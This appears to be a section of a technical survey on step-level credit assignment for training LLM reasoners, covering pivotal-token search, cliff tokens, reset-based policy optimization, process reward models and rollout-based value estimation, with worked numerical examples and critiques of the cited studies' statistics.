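Entropy can also help divide a solution into steps. *Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keeps those that signal a new phase of reasoning, such as "thus" or "however". It also requires a minimum distance between cuts and moves each cut to a sentence boundary. It uses these steps to distribute credit within a finished solution and doesn't sample new continuations from them. A trainer who wants to branch could sample rollouts only at these boundaries.

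### Searching for pivotal tokens

Pivotal Token Search, which the *Phi-4 Technical Report* introduced in 2024, measures the change in success directly. It starts with a question, a complete response from the model, and a way to check answers. For mathematics this is the known answer, and for code it can be a set of tests. The search then works as follows:

1. Estimate the chance of success before and after a segment of the response by sampling completions from both prefixes. At the start, the segment is the whole response.
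2. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold, discard the segment.
3. If they differ by more and the segment has several tokens, split it in two and repeat the procedure on each part.
4. If they differ by more and the segment is a single token, keep that token as pivotal.

An invented response with eight tokens, which ends in a wrong answer, shows how this goes with a threshold of 0.2:

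| Tokens in the segment | Chance before | Chance after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Split |
| 1 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Split |
| 5 to 8 | 0.15 | 0.00 | Discard |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Discard |
| 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Split |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Not pivotal |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.15 | Pivotal |

The search avoids more estimates when responses are longer. To find a single pivotal token among 500, it needs estimates at about ten prefixes instead of the 500 required to check every position.

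The trainer then turns each pivotal token into a preference pair. The prompt is the question plus the text before that token. The preferred response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. In the algebra example, both versions of step 3 begin with $12 - x$, so the pair would be a plus sign and a minus sign. The Phi-4 team took both tokens from rollouts the search had already generated, so the pairs needed no further sampling.

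A single-token pair trains the model on only one token choice, so it doesn't reinforce harmful tokens elsewhere in the solution. GPT-4o's solution, for example, contained the token "(a", which made success less likely. If a trainer used the whole solution as a preferred response, DPO would make "(a" more likely too, and the token's low initial probability would make this effect especially strong.

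The team applied the search to questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions. The first of the model's two rounds of DPO used these pairs. That round's data contained about 250,000 examples, just over half of them multiple-choice questions.

The search can miss pivotal tokens because it compares only the two ends of a segment, so a drop and a recovery within the same segment cancel. In the AIME solution that Ko and colleagues examined, the chance of success was 0.69 before the first drop and 0.80 after the model had corrected its work. A search that compared those two points would find a change of only 0.11 and discard the segment, including the two large drops inside it.

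The search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success is nearly monotone, moving mostly in one direction over the solution. Changes then add up instead of cancelling, so a large change inside a segment also produces a large difference between its ends. This assumption is reasonable for a short solution that goes wrong once, but much less so for long solutions in which the model tries an approach and then backtracks.

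The *Phi-4 Technical Report* also states that every token the search finds is pivotal, but this is only guaranteed if the success probabilities are exact. With a few dozen completions per prefix, some apparent changes in probability are only sampling noise.

### Testing whether a drop is real

*Cliff Tokens* tries to deal with this noise. Ko and colleagues compare their 64-rollout estimates before and after each token, and count the token as a cliff if

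$$\hat{p}_{\text{before}} - \hat{p}_{\text{after}} > 0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{SE}$$

where the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{\text{before}}(1-\hat{p}_{\text{before}})}{64} + \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{after}}(1-\hat{p}_{\text{after}})}{64}}$$

The factor 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 95% level. The minimum drop required ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, and is highest when the success rate is close to 50%, where estimates are noisiest.

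The 1,610 solutions, written by seven models, contained 709 cliff tokens. Almost four-fifths of the solutions had none, while nearly half of those with a cliff had more than one. Raising the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves 202 cliffs, and raising it to 0.4 leaves 80. Finding the cliffs took about 4,000 hours on A100 GPUs, because the computation required grows with the square of the solution's length. A 500-token solution needs about 8 million tokens of rollouts.

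Many of these cliffs can't be real drops. For 207 of the 709, or 29%, the model had given the token a probability above 99%. By the formula above, such a token can lower the chance of success by at most 0.01. The study's sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, so the model would have written this token every time and the true drop was zero. The test produces these false alarms because it runs at every token, and a long solution has many. When the true chance of success is one half, noise alone passes the threshold at about three in a thousand positions. Less certain tokens must also produce false alarms, and if they do so at the same rate, about 40% of all the cliffs are noise.

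Fresh rollouts show that many of the other cliffs are real. Ko and colleagues took failed solutions with at least one cliff and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school-level problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 38% and 36%, but they came from only four solutions. The difference between the models fits the noise explanation, since 44% of Qwen3-4B's cliffs were at tokens it was almost certain to write, compared with 22% of Llama's.

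They also compared cutting before the first cliff with cutting at the tokens from *Critical Tokens Matter*, after which success had become almost impossible. Cutting before the cliff led to more successful continuations in 18 of 19 comparisons. It is therefore better to cut before a large drop than to wait until the solution is almost certain to fail.

Noise also complicates their test of a search that uses less compute. Much like Pivotal Token Search, it compared the chance of success only at the ends of short chunks. It found 41% of the cliffs with four-token chunks and 35% with 32-token chunks. They attribute the misses to success probabilities that fall and quickly recover. That surely happens in long stretches, but a real recovery within four tokens should be unusual. A single estimate that happened to be too low would also look like a drop followed at once by a recovery. The result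 therefore probably understates how well segment searches work.

Ko and colleagues trained on single-token pairs built from the GSM8K training problems. The rejected token was a cliff, and the preferred one was any of the ten most likely tokens that did not cause a similar drop when tested with 64 rollouts. They trained separately on three kinds of cliff. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. cDPO is the method from *Critical Tokens Matter*, which weights the tokens of whole solutions.

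| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 48.1 | 39.3 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 51.6 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 83.2 / 47.6 | 40.8 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 52.6 |
| cDPO | 84.7 / 49.1 | 45.1 / 26.3 | 66.4 / 54.0 |
| Cliffs where the model was over 99% sure | 82.1 / 48.5 | 41.5 / 26.6 | 63.7 / 51.9 |
| Cliffs at the model's top choice, less sure | 84.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 27.9 | 66.8 / 53.7 |
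| Cliffs where the model didn't write its top choice | 83.1 / 49.1 | 45.6 / 29.6 | 66.8 / 54.9 |

Training on cliffs at less certain tokens beat DPO on whole solutions in nearly every case and roughly matched cDPO. It updated the model at only about 13,000 to 47,000 token positions, compared with two million or more for the other methods, though that count excludes the rollouts needed to find the cliffs.

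Cliffs at near-certain tokens helped least. Ko and colleagues say this is because training can hardly shift a choice the model is so sure of. A simpler explanation is that there was no drop to learn from. Yet pairs from these cliffs still raised GSM8K accuracy by about two points for the two smaller models, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on finding a real drop. The amount of data also matters. When all three kinds had the same number of pairs, the gap on GSM8K shrank to less than a point for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, and for Llama-3.2-1B the near-certain cliffs did best.

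### Why a good choice of prefix should help

Searching with rollouts takes too much compute to repeat throughout training, so Samanta and colleagues prompt the model itself to identify the first error. They support this with an argument about how much a trainer gains from knowing which prefixes to use.

The argument builds on conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. The algorithm samples prefixes that the current policy $\pi$ reaches, tries different next steps, and estimates their values with rollouts. It then forms a second policy, $\pi^+$, that takes the best step at every prefix, and mixes the two:

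$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi^+$$

The weight $\alpha$ has to be small because the estimates describe what happens when $\pi$ writes the rest of the solution. The more the policy changes, the more often it reaches prefixes that the estimates don't cover. A bound expresses this trade-off:

$$J(\pi_\alpha) - J(\pi) \ge \alpha H \mathbb{A} - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 H^3 R$$

Here $J$ is a policy's success rate, $H$ is the number of steps, and $R$ is the largest possible reward per step. $\mathbb{A}$ is the advantage of the step that $\pi^+$ takes, averaged over the prefixes that $\pi$ reaches. The gain is proportional to $\alpha$, but the penalty is proportional to $\alpha^2$. The best $\alpha$ is therefore proportional to $\mathbb{A}$, and the guaranteed improvement at that $\alpha$ is proportional to $\mathbb{A}^2$.

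A prefix is improvable if some next step has an advantage of at least $\tau$. Let $p$ be the share of visited prefixes that are improvable. If the other prefixes offer almost no advantage, $\mathbb{A}$ may be as small as $\tau p$. A trainer who samples prefixes at random has to measure this small average, but with an oracle (a perfect test for improvable prefixes), the trainer can sample only those and measure an advantage of at least $\tau$. The noise per sample is about the same in both cases, and the number of samples needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size. Sampling with the oracle therefore takes about $p^2$ times as many samples as random sampling.

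The oracle also allows a larger update. If the policy changes only at improvable prefixes, it changes at a fraction $p$ of the prefixes it visits, so the penalty in the bound shrinks by the same factor. The best $\alpha$ is then proportional to $\tau$ instead of $\tau p$, and the improvement per iteration grows by a factor of order $1/p$.

Take $p = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, which is the advantage of the correct line at step 3 in the algebra example. With ten steps and a maximum reward of 1, the theorem gives:

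| | Random prefixes | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage to measure | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Relative number of rollouts | 100 | 1 |
| Guaranteed rise in success rate per iteration | 0.0008 percentage points | 0.004 percentage points |

The oracle saves 99% of the rollouts. The guaranteed improvement is 5 times as large rather than 10 because the theorem's constants halve the oracle version's guarantee. Both guarantees are far too small to predict what training will achieve, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

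The saving in rollouts also doesn't count the compute the oracle uses. With $p = 0.1$, the trainer has to test about ten prefixes for every one it keeps, which makes sense only if a test takes much less compute than a rollout. But the factor of $p^2$ isn't just the result of a loose proof. Samanta and colleagues construct a one-step task in which a trainer that draws too few random samples has at least an 18% chance of concluding that the better policy offers no improvement.

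The oracle in the theorem finds prefixes where a better next step would raise the chance of success, but a model that looks for its first error may choose a later prefix. In the example with the thirty numbers, it would choose the bad addition. By then the prefix already contains the valid but risky plan, and continuations from there succeed only 12% of the time.

### Random and self-chosen resets in training

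Samanta and colleagues tested two training methods. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) cuts a failed solution at a random step. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the model with its failed solution, split into numbered steps, and the information that the answer is wrong. The model gives the number of the step where the reasoning first went wrong, and SRPO cuts the solution just before that step.

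The methods differ only in where they place the cut. For each problem, the trainer samples solutions until one fails, and takes the prefix from that one. The model then writes four solutions from the prompt and four continuations from the cut. Each group of four has its own mean and standard deviation, as in GRPO, and the trainer leaves the prefix out of the update. It also leaves the failed solution out of both groups, because it selected that solution for failing and including it would bias the average. Plain GRPO gets eight solutions from the prompt, so the budgets are roughly equal.

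They also tried sampling all eight continuations from one cut, or four from each of two cuts. The even split between prompt and cut did best on most benchmarks for both models, so the trainer still needs ordinary solutions sampled from the prompt.

The models were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Each trained on 400 olympiad-style mathematics problems for two passes, which is only about two dozen updates. Samanta and colleagues then tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Some of the results, in percent with the standard deviation between seeds, are:

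| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Qwen | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| StrategyQA | OLMo | 55.0 | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
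| Physics | Qwen | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| Physics | OLMo | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten benchmarks for Qwen and six for OLMo. RRPO was comparable to GRPO overall, as Samanta and colleagues say, but the two differed greatly on some benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA and physics, RRPO did much better than GRPO for Qwen and much worse for OLMo. RRPO's results for OLMo also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of almost 26 points on CommonsenseQA.

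None of the methods improved Qwen on the olympiad problems, which came from the same source as the training data. The large gains were in science and common sense. Samanta and colleagues see this as generalization beyond the training problems. It could also mean that training changed something other than mathematical skill, such as how reliably the model follows the step-by-step format. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. With only three seeds and swings this large, the results are also weak evidence that better credit assignment caused the gains.

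The coding experiment is more direct. OLMo trained on 383 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with some of each problem's tests held back for evaluation. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and matched GRPO's pass rates two to three times as fast. RRPO again did about as well as GRPO. Since training and evaluation used the same problems, SRPO's results show faster learning on those problems, not an ability to solve new ones. In a run with one seed, SRPO's training took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's, because the second group can't start until the model has found the error in a failed solution. Naming the error took almost no time, since nearly every answer was just a number.

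SRPO had an advantage in coding even though its cuts were imperfect. Samanta and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, to find the first error in the same failed programs, which had about 17 steps on average. About half of OLMo's cuts came at or before that error, and the rest came after it, which left the error in the prefix. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the prefix was free of errors, compared with 16.3% when it contained the first error.

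If each continuation had the same independent chance of success, those figures would correspond to success rates of about 8% and 4%. Even a clean prefix was therefore a poor starting point. Some of the gap may also reflect easier problems, since a model that understands a problem well is more likely to both find and fix its mistake. An experiment could rule this out only by cutting the same failed solution in both places.

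### How a bad choice shows

As in GRPO, a group provides no training signal if its continuations all succeed or all fail. With four continuations, this happens with probability $V^4 + (1-V)^4$. In the algebra example, the probability is 16% for a cut after step 2, where $V$ is 0.60. It rises to 66% after the sign error, where most continuations fail, and to 52% after the correct expansion, where most succeed.

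In the coding experiment, between 65% and 88% of the groups from a cut had four identical outcomes and therefore gave no signal, compared with 31% to 66% of the groups from the prompt. Usually all four failed. At the start of training, only 3.9% of the continuations from a cut passed, and 87.5% of those groups had no signal. By the end, 12.5% passed and the share without a signal had fallen to 65.6%. In the groups with a signal, each token usually received an update about 1.2 times as strong as in the groups from the prompt, partly because the loss averages over fewer tokens when the prefix is left out.

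When every continuation in a group fails, the cut may have come after the error, the problem may be too hard for the model, or the model may make the same mistake every time it reaches that point. Solutions from the prompt help distinguish these causes. If the model sometimes succeeds from the prompt but never from the cut, the prefix probably contains something harmful, and the trainer should cut earlier. Four solutions are too few to decide this for one problem, but an average over many problems would show whether the cuts tend to come too late. Samanta and colleagues report that continuations from a cut started with lower pass rates than solutions from the prompt. This is expected, since about half the prefixes contained an error, but bad plans like the one in the addition example could have the same effect.

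If every continuation succeeds, the original failure was probably due to a rare mistake after the cut. The trainer can cut later or sample more continuations so that the mistake is more likely to appear again.

Mixed outcomes don't prove that the cut was well placed either, since the difference may come from a much later step. A trainer can check this by grouping the continuations by their next step and comparing the groups' success rates, although that takes many more than four continuations.

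A cut after the error is harder to notice when some continuations recover, because the group's training signal then looks normal. In the algebra example, a trainer who cuts after the sign error rewards the continuations that catch it. The model learns to repair sign errors, which is useful, but not to make fewer of them, because the prefix containing the error is excluded from the update. Only the four solutions that start at the prompt train the model to avoid the error.

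## Judging which branch is better

A trainer who has cut a solution and has two or more continuations needs a way to judge which is better. The trainer can count successes over many rollouts, ask a stronger model, train a smaller model to score or rank steps, or ask people. These methods differ in what they measure and how much they cost.

| Source | Main cost | What it measures | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
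| Rollouts and a verifier | Many completions for every new prefix | Chance that the continuing model reaches an accepted answer | Random noise, and credit for wrong steps that end in right answers |
| Stronger model as judge | One careful reading per solution | Usually whether each step is correct | Misses some mistakes, often the same ones when asked again |
| Learned scorer or ranker | Labels and training, then very little | Whatever its training labels measured | Bias, especially on unfamiliar text |
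| People | Expert time | Correctness or promise, depending on the question | Miss mistakes on hard problems and apply different standards |

### How many rollouts a verdict needs

With rollouts, a trainer can calculate the random error in advance. If the model writes $n$ independent continuations after each of two steps, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{Q_a(1-Q_a) + Q_b(1-Q_b)}{n}}$$

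In the algebra example, eight rollouts per branch make the gap of 0.75 about 4.5 standard errors wide, so the trainer will almost never rank the two steps wrongly. A gap of two standard errors is enough for the better step to come out ahead about 98% of the time, but small gaps need many more rollouts to reach that level:

| Action values | Gap | Rollouts per branch for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
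| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.30 | 21 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 196 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.05 | 796 |
| 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.02 | about 5,000 |

Halving the gap between two steps' success rates roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to tell which is better. With eight rollouts per branch, a step with a true success rate of 0.60 scores higher than one with a rate of 0.50 in 56% of comparisons, ties in 18% and scores lower in 25%.

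Small mistakes therefore take many more rollouts to locate than large ones. Methods that look only for large changes, such as Pivotal Token Search, need fewer rollouts. But a solution can also fail gradually. If twenty steps each lower the chance of success by 0.02, together they lower it by 0.40, and no realistic number of rollouts would identify any one of them.

### Turning rollouts into step labels

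*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a widely copied way to label steps without human annotators. A model called the completer finishes the solution several times from each step. A hard label marks the step as good if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and a soft label records the fraction that do. These labels are the training data for a process reward model (PRM).

The team checked the method against 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. They became less accurate with more completions, which the team attributes to false positives.

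In the algebra example, each completion after the sign error has a 10% chance of success. If at least one succeeds, the error gets a "good" label. The probability of this is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. Too few completions cause the opposite mistake on hard problems. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, there is a 66% chance that all eight completions fail and the step gets a "bad" label.

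Hard labels are especially poor for comparing branches because they discard the success counts. With eight completions, both versions of step 3 get a "good" label 57% of the time and tie, although their success counts would nearly always differ. Keeping the counts is therefore better for a trainer who wants to rank the branches.

Later work found more serious problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from rollouts, a 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge, and people. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that every step is correct. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones. They also had each PRM choose the best of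 eight solutions to a problem and measured how often its choice had the right answer.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench, average | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels worked best on GSM8K, the easiest set, and worst on Omni-MATH, the hardest. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on rollout labels found the first error in 12% of flawed solutions and rejected 46% of flawless ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels found the first error in 22% of flawed solutions and rejected 5% of flawless ones. This is expected from the arithmetic, since on hard problems the model often fails even after a correct step.

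The order reverses when the PRMs choose among eight solutions, but their scores are within a point of each other, and taking the most common answer scores 66.2, higher than all three. That test also counts only final answers, so rejecting a solution with flawed reasoning doesn't raise a PRM's score if the solution happens to have the right answer.

The rollout labels also took the most compute of any machine-generated labels. If the solutions averaged ten steps, generating eight completions per step would require up to 69 million completions, while a judge has to read each solution only once.

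Models that reason better also tend to judge better, at least in mathematics and coding, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues prompted it directly, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. *SCAN* (2025) describes training a PRM on a judge's labels as distilling the larger model's ability to find errors into a smaller one. Much of that ability can be lost in training. The small PRM trained on the 72-billion-parameter judge's labels scored 46.5, about 15 points below the judge.

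Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of labels by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. The PRM trained on this smaller set located errors much better than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

But some disagreements arise because a step can be correct and still be unlikely to lead to the right answer. In the example with the thirty numbers, adding one at a time was a valid plan that left a 12% chance of success. If eight completions are sampled after that step, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. When they do, the rollouts mark the plan as an error, the judge marks it as correct, and the filter drops the solution. Dropping it suits a PRM meant to check logic, but a trainer who wants to know which steps help this particular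 model loses some of the most informative cases.

### Who continues the solution

The choice of which model writes the rollouts also affects how visible a mistake is. Suppose three models continue from the two versions of step 3 in the algebra problem. The figures for the strong and weak solvers are invented:

| Who continues | After the correct line | After the sign error | Gap | Rollouts per branch for two standard errors |
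|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 2 |
| A strong solver | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 67 |
| A weak solver | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 35 |

The formula is only a rough guide when the number of rollouts is very small. The sign error is much harder to detect with either the strong solver or the weak one, because the strong solver usually corrects it and the weak solver usually fails even after the correct line.

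*Math-Shepherd* found that larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, and that removing the test questions from the completer's training data made the labels much worse. The completers were apparently too weak for these problems rather than too strong, and the paper recommends letting the completer learn the questions in advance. If this training went far enough, though, the completer would know the answer and reach it regardless of the previous step.

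In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of continuing model, which they call the prover, as a design decision. They reward each step by its advantage under the prover, in addition to the usual reward for the final answer. The choice of prover affects how clearly the rewards separate good steps from bad ones, but it doesn't change which solutions are best, because Jia and colleagues showed that any policy's advantages are valid step rewards.

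They prove that a useful prover needs two properties. Its advantages should vary a lot across the steps the model in training takes, and they should not rank those steps too differently from the model's own advantages. A prover can have both properties and still be worse at solving problems than the model.

One simple prover is the model itself with $K$ attempts, keeping a correct answer if there is one. Its action value is

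$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = 1 - \big(1 - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)^K$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\mu$ is the prover. The effect on the gap between two steps depends on how hard the problem is:

| The model's action values | Gap with $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

More attempts make the steps easier to tell apart when success is rare and harder to tell apart when it is common. A step's value under the prover always rises with its value under the model, so two steps at the same prefix rank in the same order under both.

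The wider gap doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed to rank the branches, because each attempt by the prover uses $K$ rollouts. Telling a success rate of 0.05 from one of 0.01 at two standard errors takes 144 single rollouts per branch. With $K=4$ it takes 36 groups of four, which is also 144 rollouts. The benefit must come from how the scores affect training or search, by giving more weight to progress at prefixes from which the model rarely succeeds.

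Setlur and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma models with MATH problems. They trained verifiers to predict the combined score and used them in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself as the prover.

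In reinforcement learning, adding step rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better than the other prover tested for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, even though both models soon became better than it at solving problems. When the step rewards were instead a strong prover's action values, the model learned only to rephrase the question, an extreme case of the padding problem.

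These results give a trainer comparing branches a reason not to finish them with the strongest available model by default. A pilot run can show whether that model's success rates after different steps are all close to one. If they are, a weaker model or the model in training will show the differences between steps more clearly. The trainer should also check that the strongest model and its replacement rank a sample of steps similarly.

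### Rollouts against a learned value network

A learned value network could avoid most of the sampling. PPO already trains one, so comparing its estimates after each of two steps ranks the steps with almost no extra computation. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works by replacing PPO's value network with rollouts and keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. At each step of a training solution, the current model writes nine extra completions, and the fraction that succeed is the estimate of $V$. The trainer uses these completions only to estimate $V$, not to update the model.

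They compared both methods with reference values from 256 rollouts per prefix, for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. Between 70% and 90% of the nine-rollout estimates came within 0.05 of the reference, depending on the stage of training. The network's accuracy started low and reached only 65%.

That accuracy is less impressive for the rollouts than it sounds, because it can't come from prefixes where the outcome is uncertain. If the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates nine rollouts can give are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by more than 0.05. Most of the accurate estimates must come from prefixes where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps have little or no advantage, which fits this explanation.

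Another of their tests is closer to judging branches. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the network did little better than chance (20%). The rollouts identified the best step far more reliably.

The network had looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. A network can probably do this by recognizing which problems are easy, since the chance of success varies far more between problems than between two steps at one prefix. A trainer who plans to rank branches with a learned scorer therefore has to test it on branches, because accuracy across whole problems is little evidence of that ability.

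The network's errors were also biased. It often gave a high value to a prefix from which the model nearly always failed, and it became less accurate further into the solution. Rollouts are noisy but unbiased, so their errors average out over many updates, and training can work even if individual judgments are unreliable. Even one rollout per prefix gives an unbiased update, though accuracy improved as the number rose from one to three and then nine.

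The rollouts made each training step slower but the whole run faster:

| Model | Time per step, PPO | Time per step, rollouts | Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3 times less |
| 7 billion parameters | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

These solutions had at most 1,024 tokens. Solutions of 30,000 tokens have many more steps to complete from, and each completion takes much longer, so it would matter more that the network needs little compute per estimate.

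This result is compatible with the argument of Setlur and colleagues that rewarding a model with its own advantages adds nothing to outcome rewards. Their argument concerns the average update, which differs only in size between the two kinds of reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues improved training by reducing the noise around that average.

A trainer can also use rollouts to train a scorer, which can combine noisy evidence from many similar prefixes. Setlur and colleagues found that with a small rollout budget, it was better to cover more solutions with fewer rollouts per prefix. With a larger budget, more rollouts per prefix worked better.

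### Training a ranker on the branches of a tree

A scorer used only to rank steps can be trained directly on rankings. *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of partial solutions for each problem. The model writes several possible next steps from the current prefix. The method estimates the value of each step with eight rollouts, extends the best one, and repeats until the solution ends.

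Two steps from the same prefix form a pair if their success rates differ by at least 0.375, or three successes out of eight. The trainer completes the better step with one of its successful rollouts and the worse step with one of its failed ones. The verifier then learns to minimize

$$-\sum_{i=d}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+_{1:i}) - r(x, y^-_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the step where the two solutions diverge, $n$ is the last step, and $r$ is the verifier's score for the problem $x$ and the solution up to step $i$. The shared steps before $d$ don't enter the loss.

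The minimum gap removes much of the noise, but not all of it. When one step is worth 0.60 and the other 0.50, it discards 76% of comparisons, and the better step wins 80% of the rest. Without a minimum gap, the better step wins 69% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. When both steps are worth 0.50, chance alone produces a large enough gap 21% of the time. A higher threshold removes more of these false pairs but also leaves fewer close comparisons to learn from. He et al. found that raising the threshold helped up to a point, and that a threshold of 0.5 was too high.

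They tested the verifier by having it choose among 64 solutions to each problem. The table compares it with a verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s kind of labels and with taking the most common answer. Accuracy is for GSM8K and then MATH500:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Most common answer | Step labels | Tree-trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 / 17.0 | 74.9 / 21.2 | 82.8 / 26.8 |
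| Mistral-7B trained on more mathematics | 83.6 / 35.0 | 87.1 / 35.4 | 87.7 / 37.2 |
| WizardMath-7B | 88.9 / 38.8 | 89.2 / 39.8 | 90.1 / 40.2 |

The ranker was better in every case, with less than a quarter of the step-label verifier's training data. Its lead shrank from eight points to about one on GSM8K when the solutions came from stronger models. A ranker trained on pairs of steps also did better than versions trained to compare whole solutions or single tokens.

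These tests show that the ranker can choose good solutions, not that it can assign credit to individual steps. After the solutions diverge, the loss compares prefixes with different text and always favours the successful solution, even where one of its later steps was poor. The resulting score is closer to an estimate of $V$ than to an advantage. To reward individual steps with it, a trainer should use the change in score from one step to the next, but He and colleagues didn't test the verifier in reinforcement learning.

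### Judging without a verifier

Everything so far has relied on a program that can check the final answer. Many tasks, including essays, advice and most open-ended instructions, have no such program. A trainer can still compare branches, but a model or a person has to judge which is better.

A scorer can sometimes replace the answer key. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier on mathematics solutions with known answers, then used it to label steps in solutions without needing the answer or any rollouts. They counted a step as an error if it lowered the verifier's confidence by more than a chosen proportion. With a threshold of 50%, the method found 90% of the arithmetic errors in their test, and 85% of the steps it flagged were real errors. With a threshold of 90%, it found only 80% of the errors, but 94% of the flagged steps were real errors.

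Arithmetic errors are easy to detect, though, and a proportional threshold ignores the absolute size of a drop. At the 50% threshold, a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 would count as an error, but the larger fall from 0.90 to 0.50 would not. Training the verifier also required known answers. Liu and colleagues' survey finds that reward models often become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, so a scorer trained on school mathematics may not transfer to legal argument.

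For open-ended instructions, *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing reward models, which score a finished response by how much people would probably like it. It samples 64 responses to each prompt, splits them into sentences, and merges sentences with similar wording into a single node, which turns the separate responses into a tree. Each node's value is the average score of the finished responses that pass through it, and nodes with different values form the preference pairs.

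Merging by wording needs no new rollouts from chosen prefixes, but the branches share a prefix only approximately. It is also risky in mathematics, where $12 - x + 5$ and $12 - x - 5$ differ by one character. A loose similarity threshold would merge the correct line with the sign error and hide the difference the trainer needs to find.

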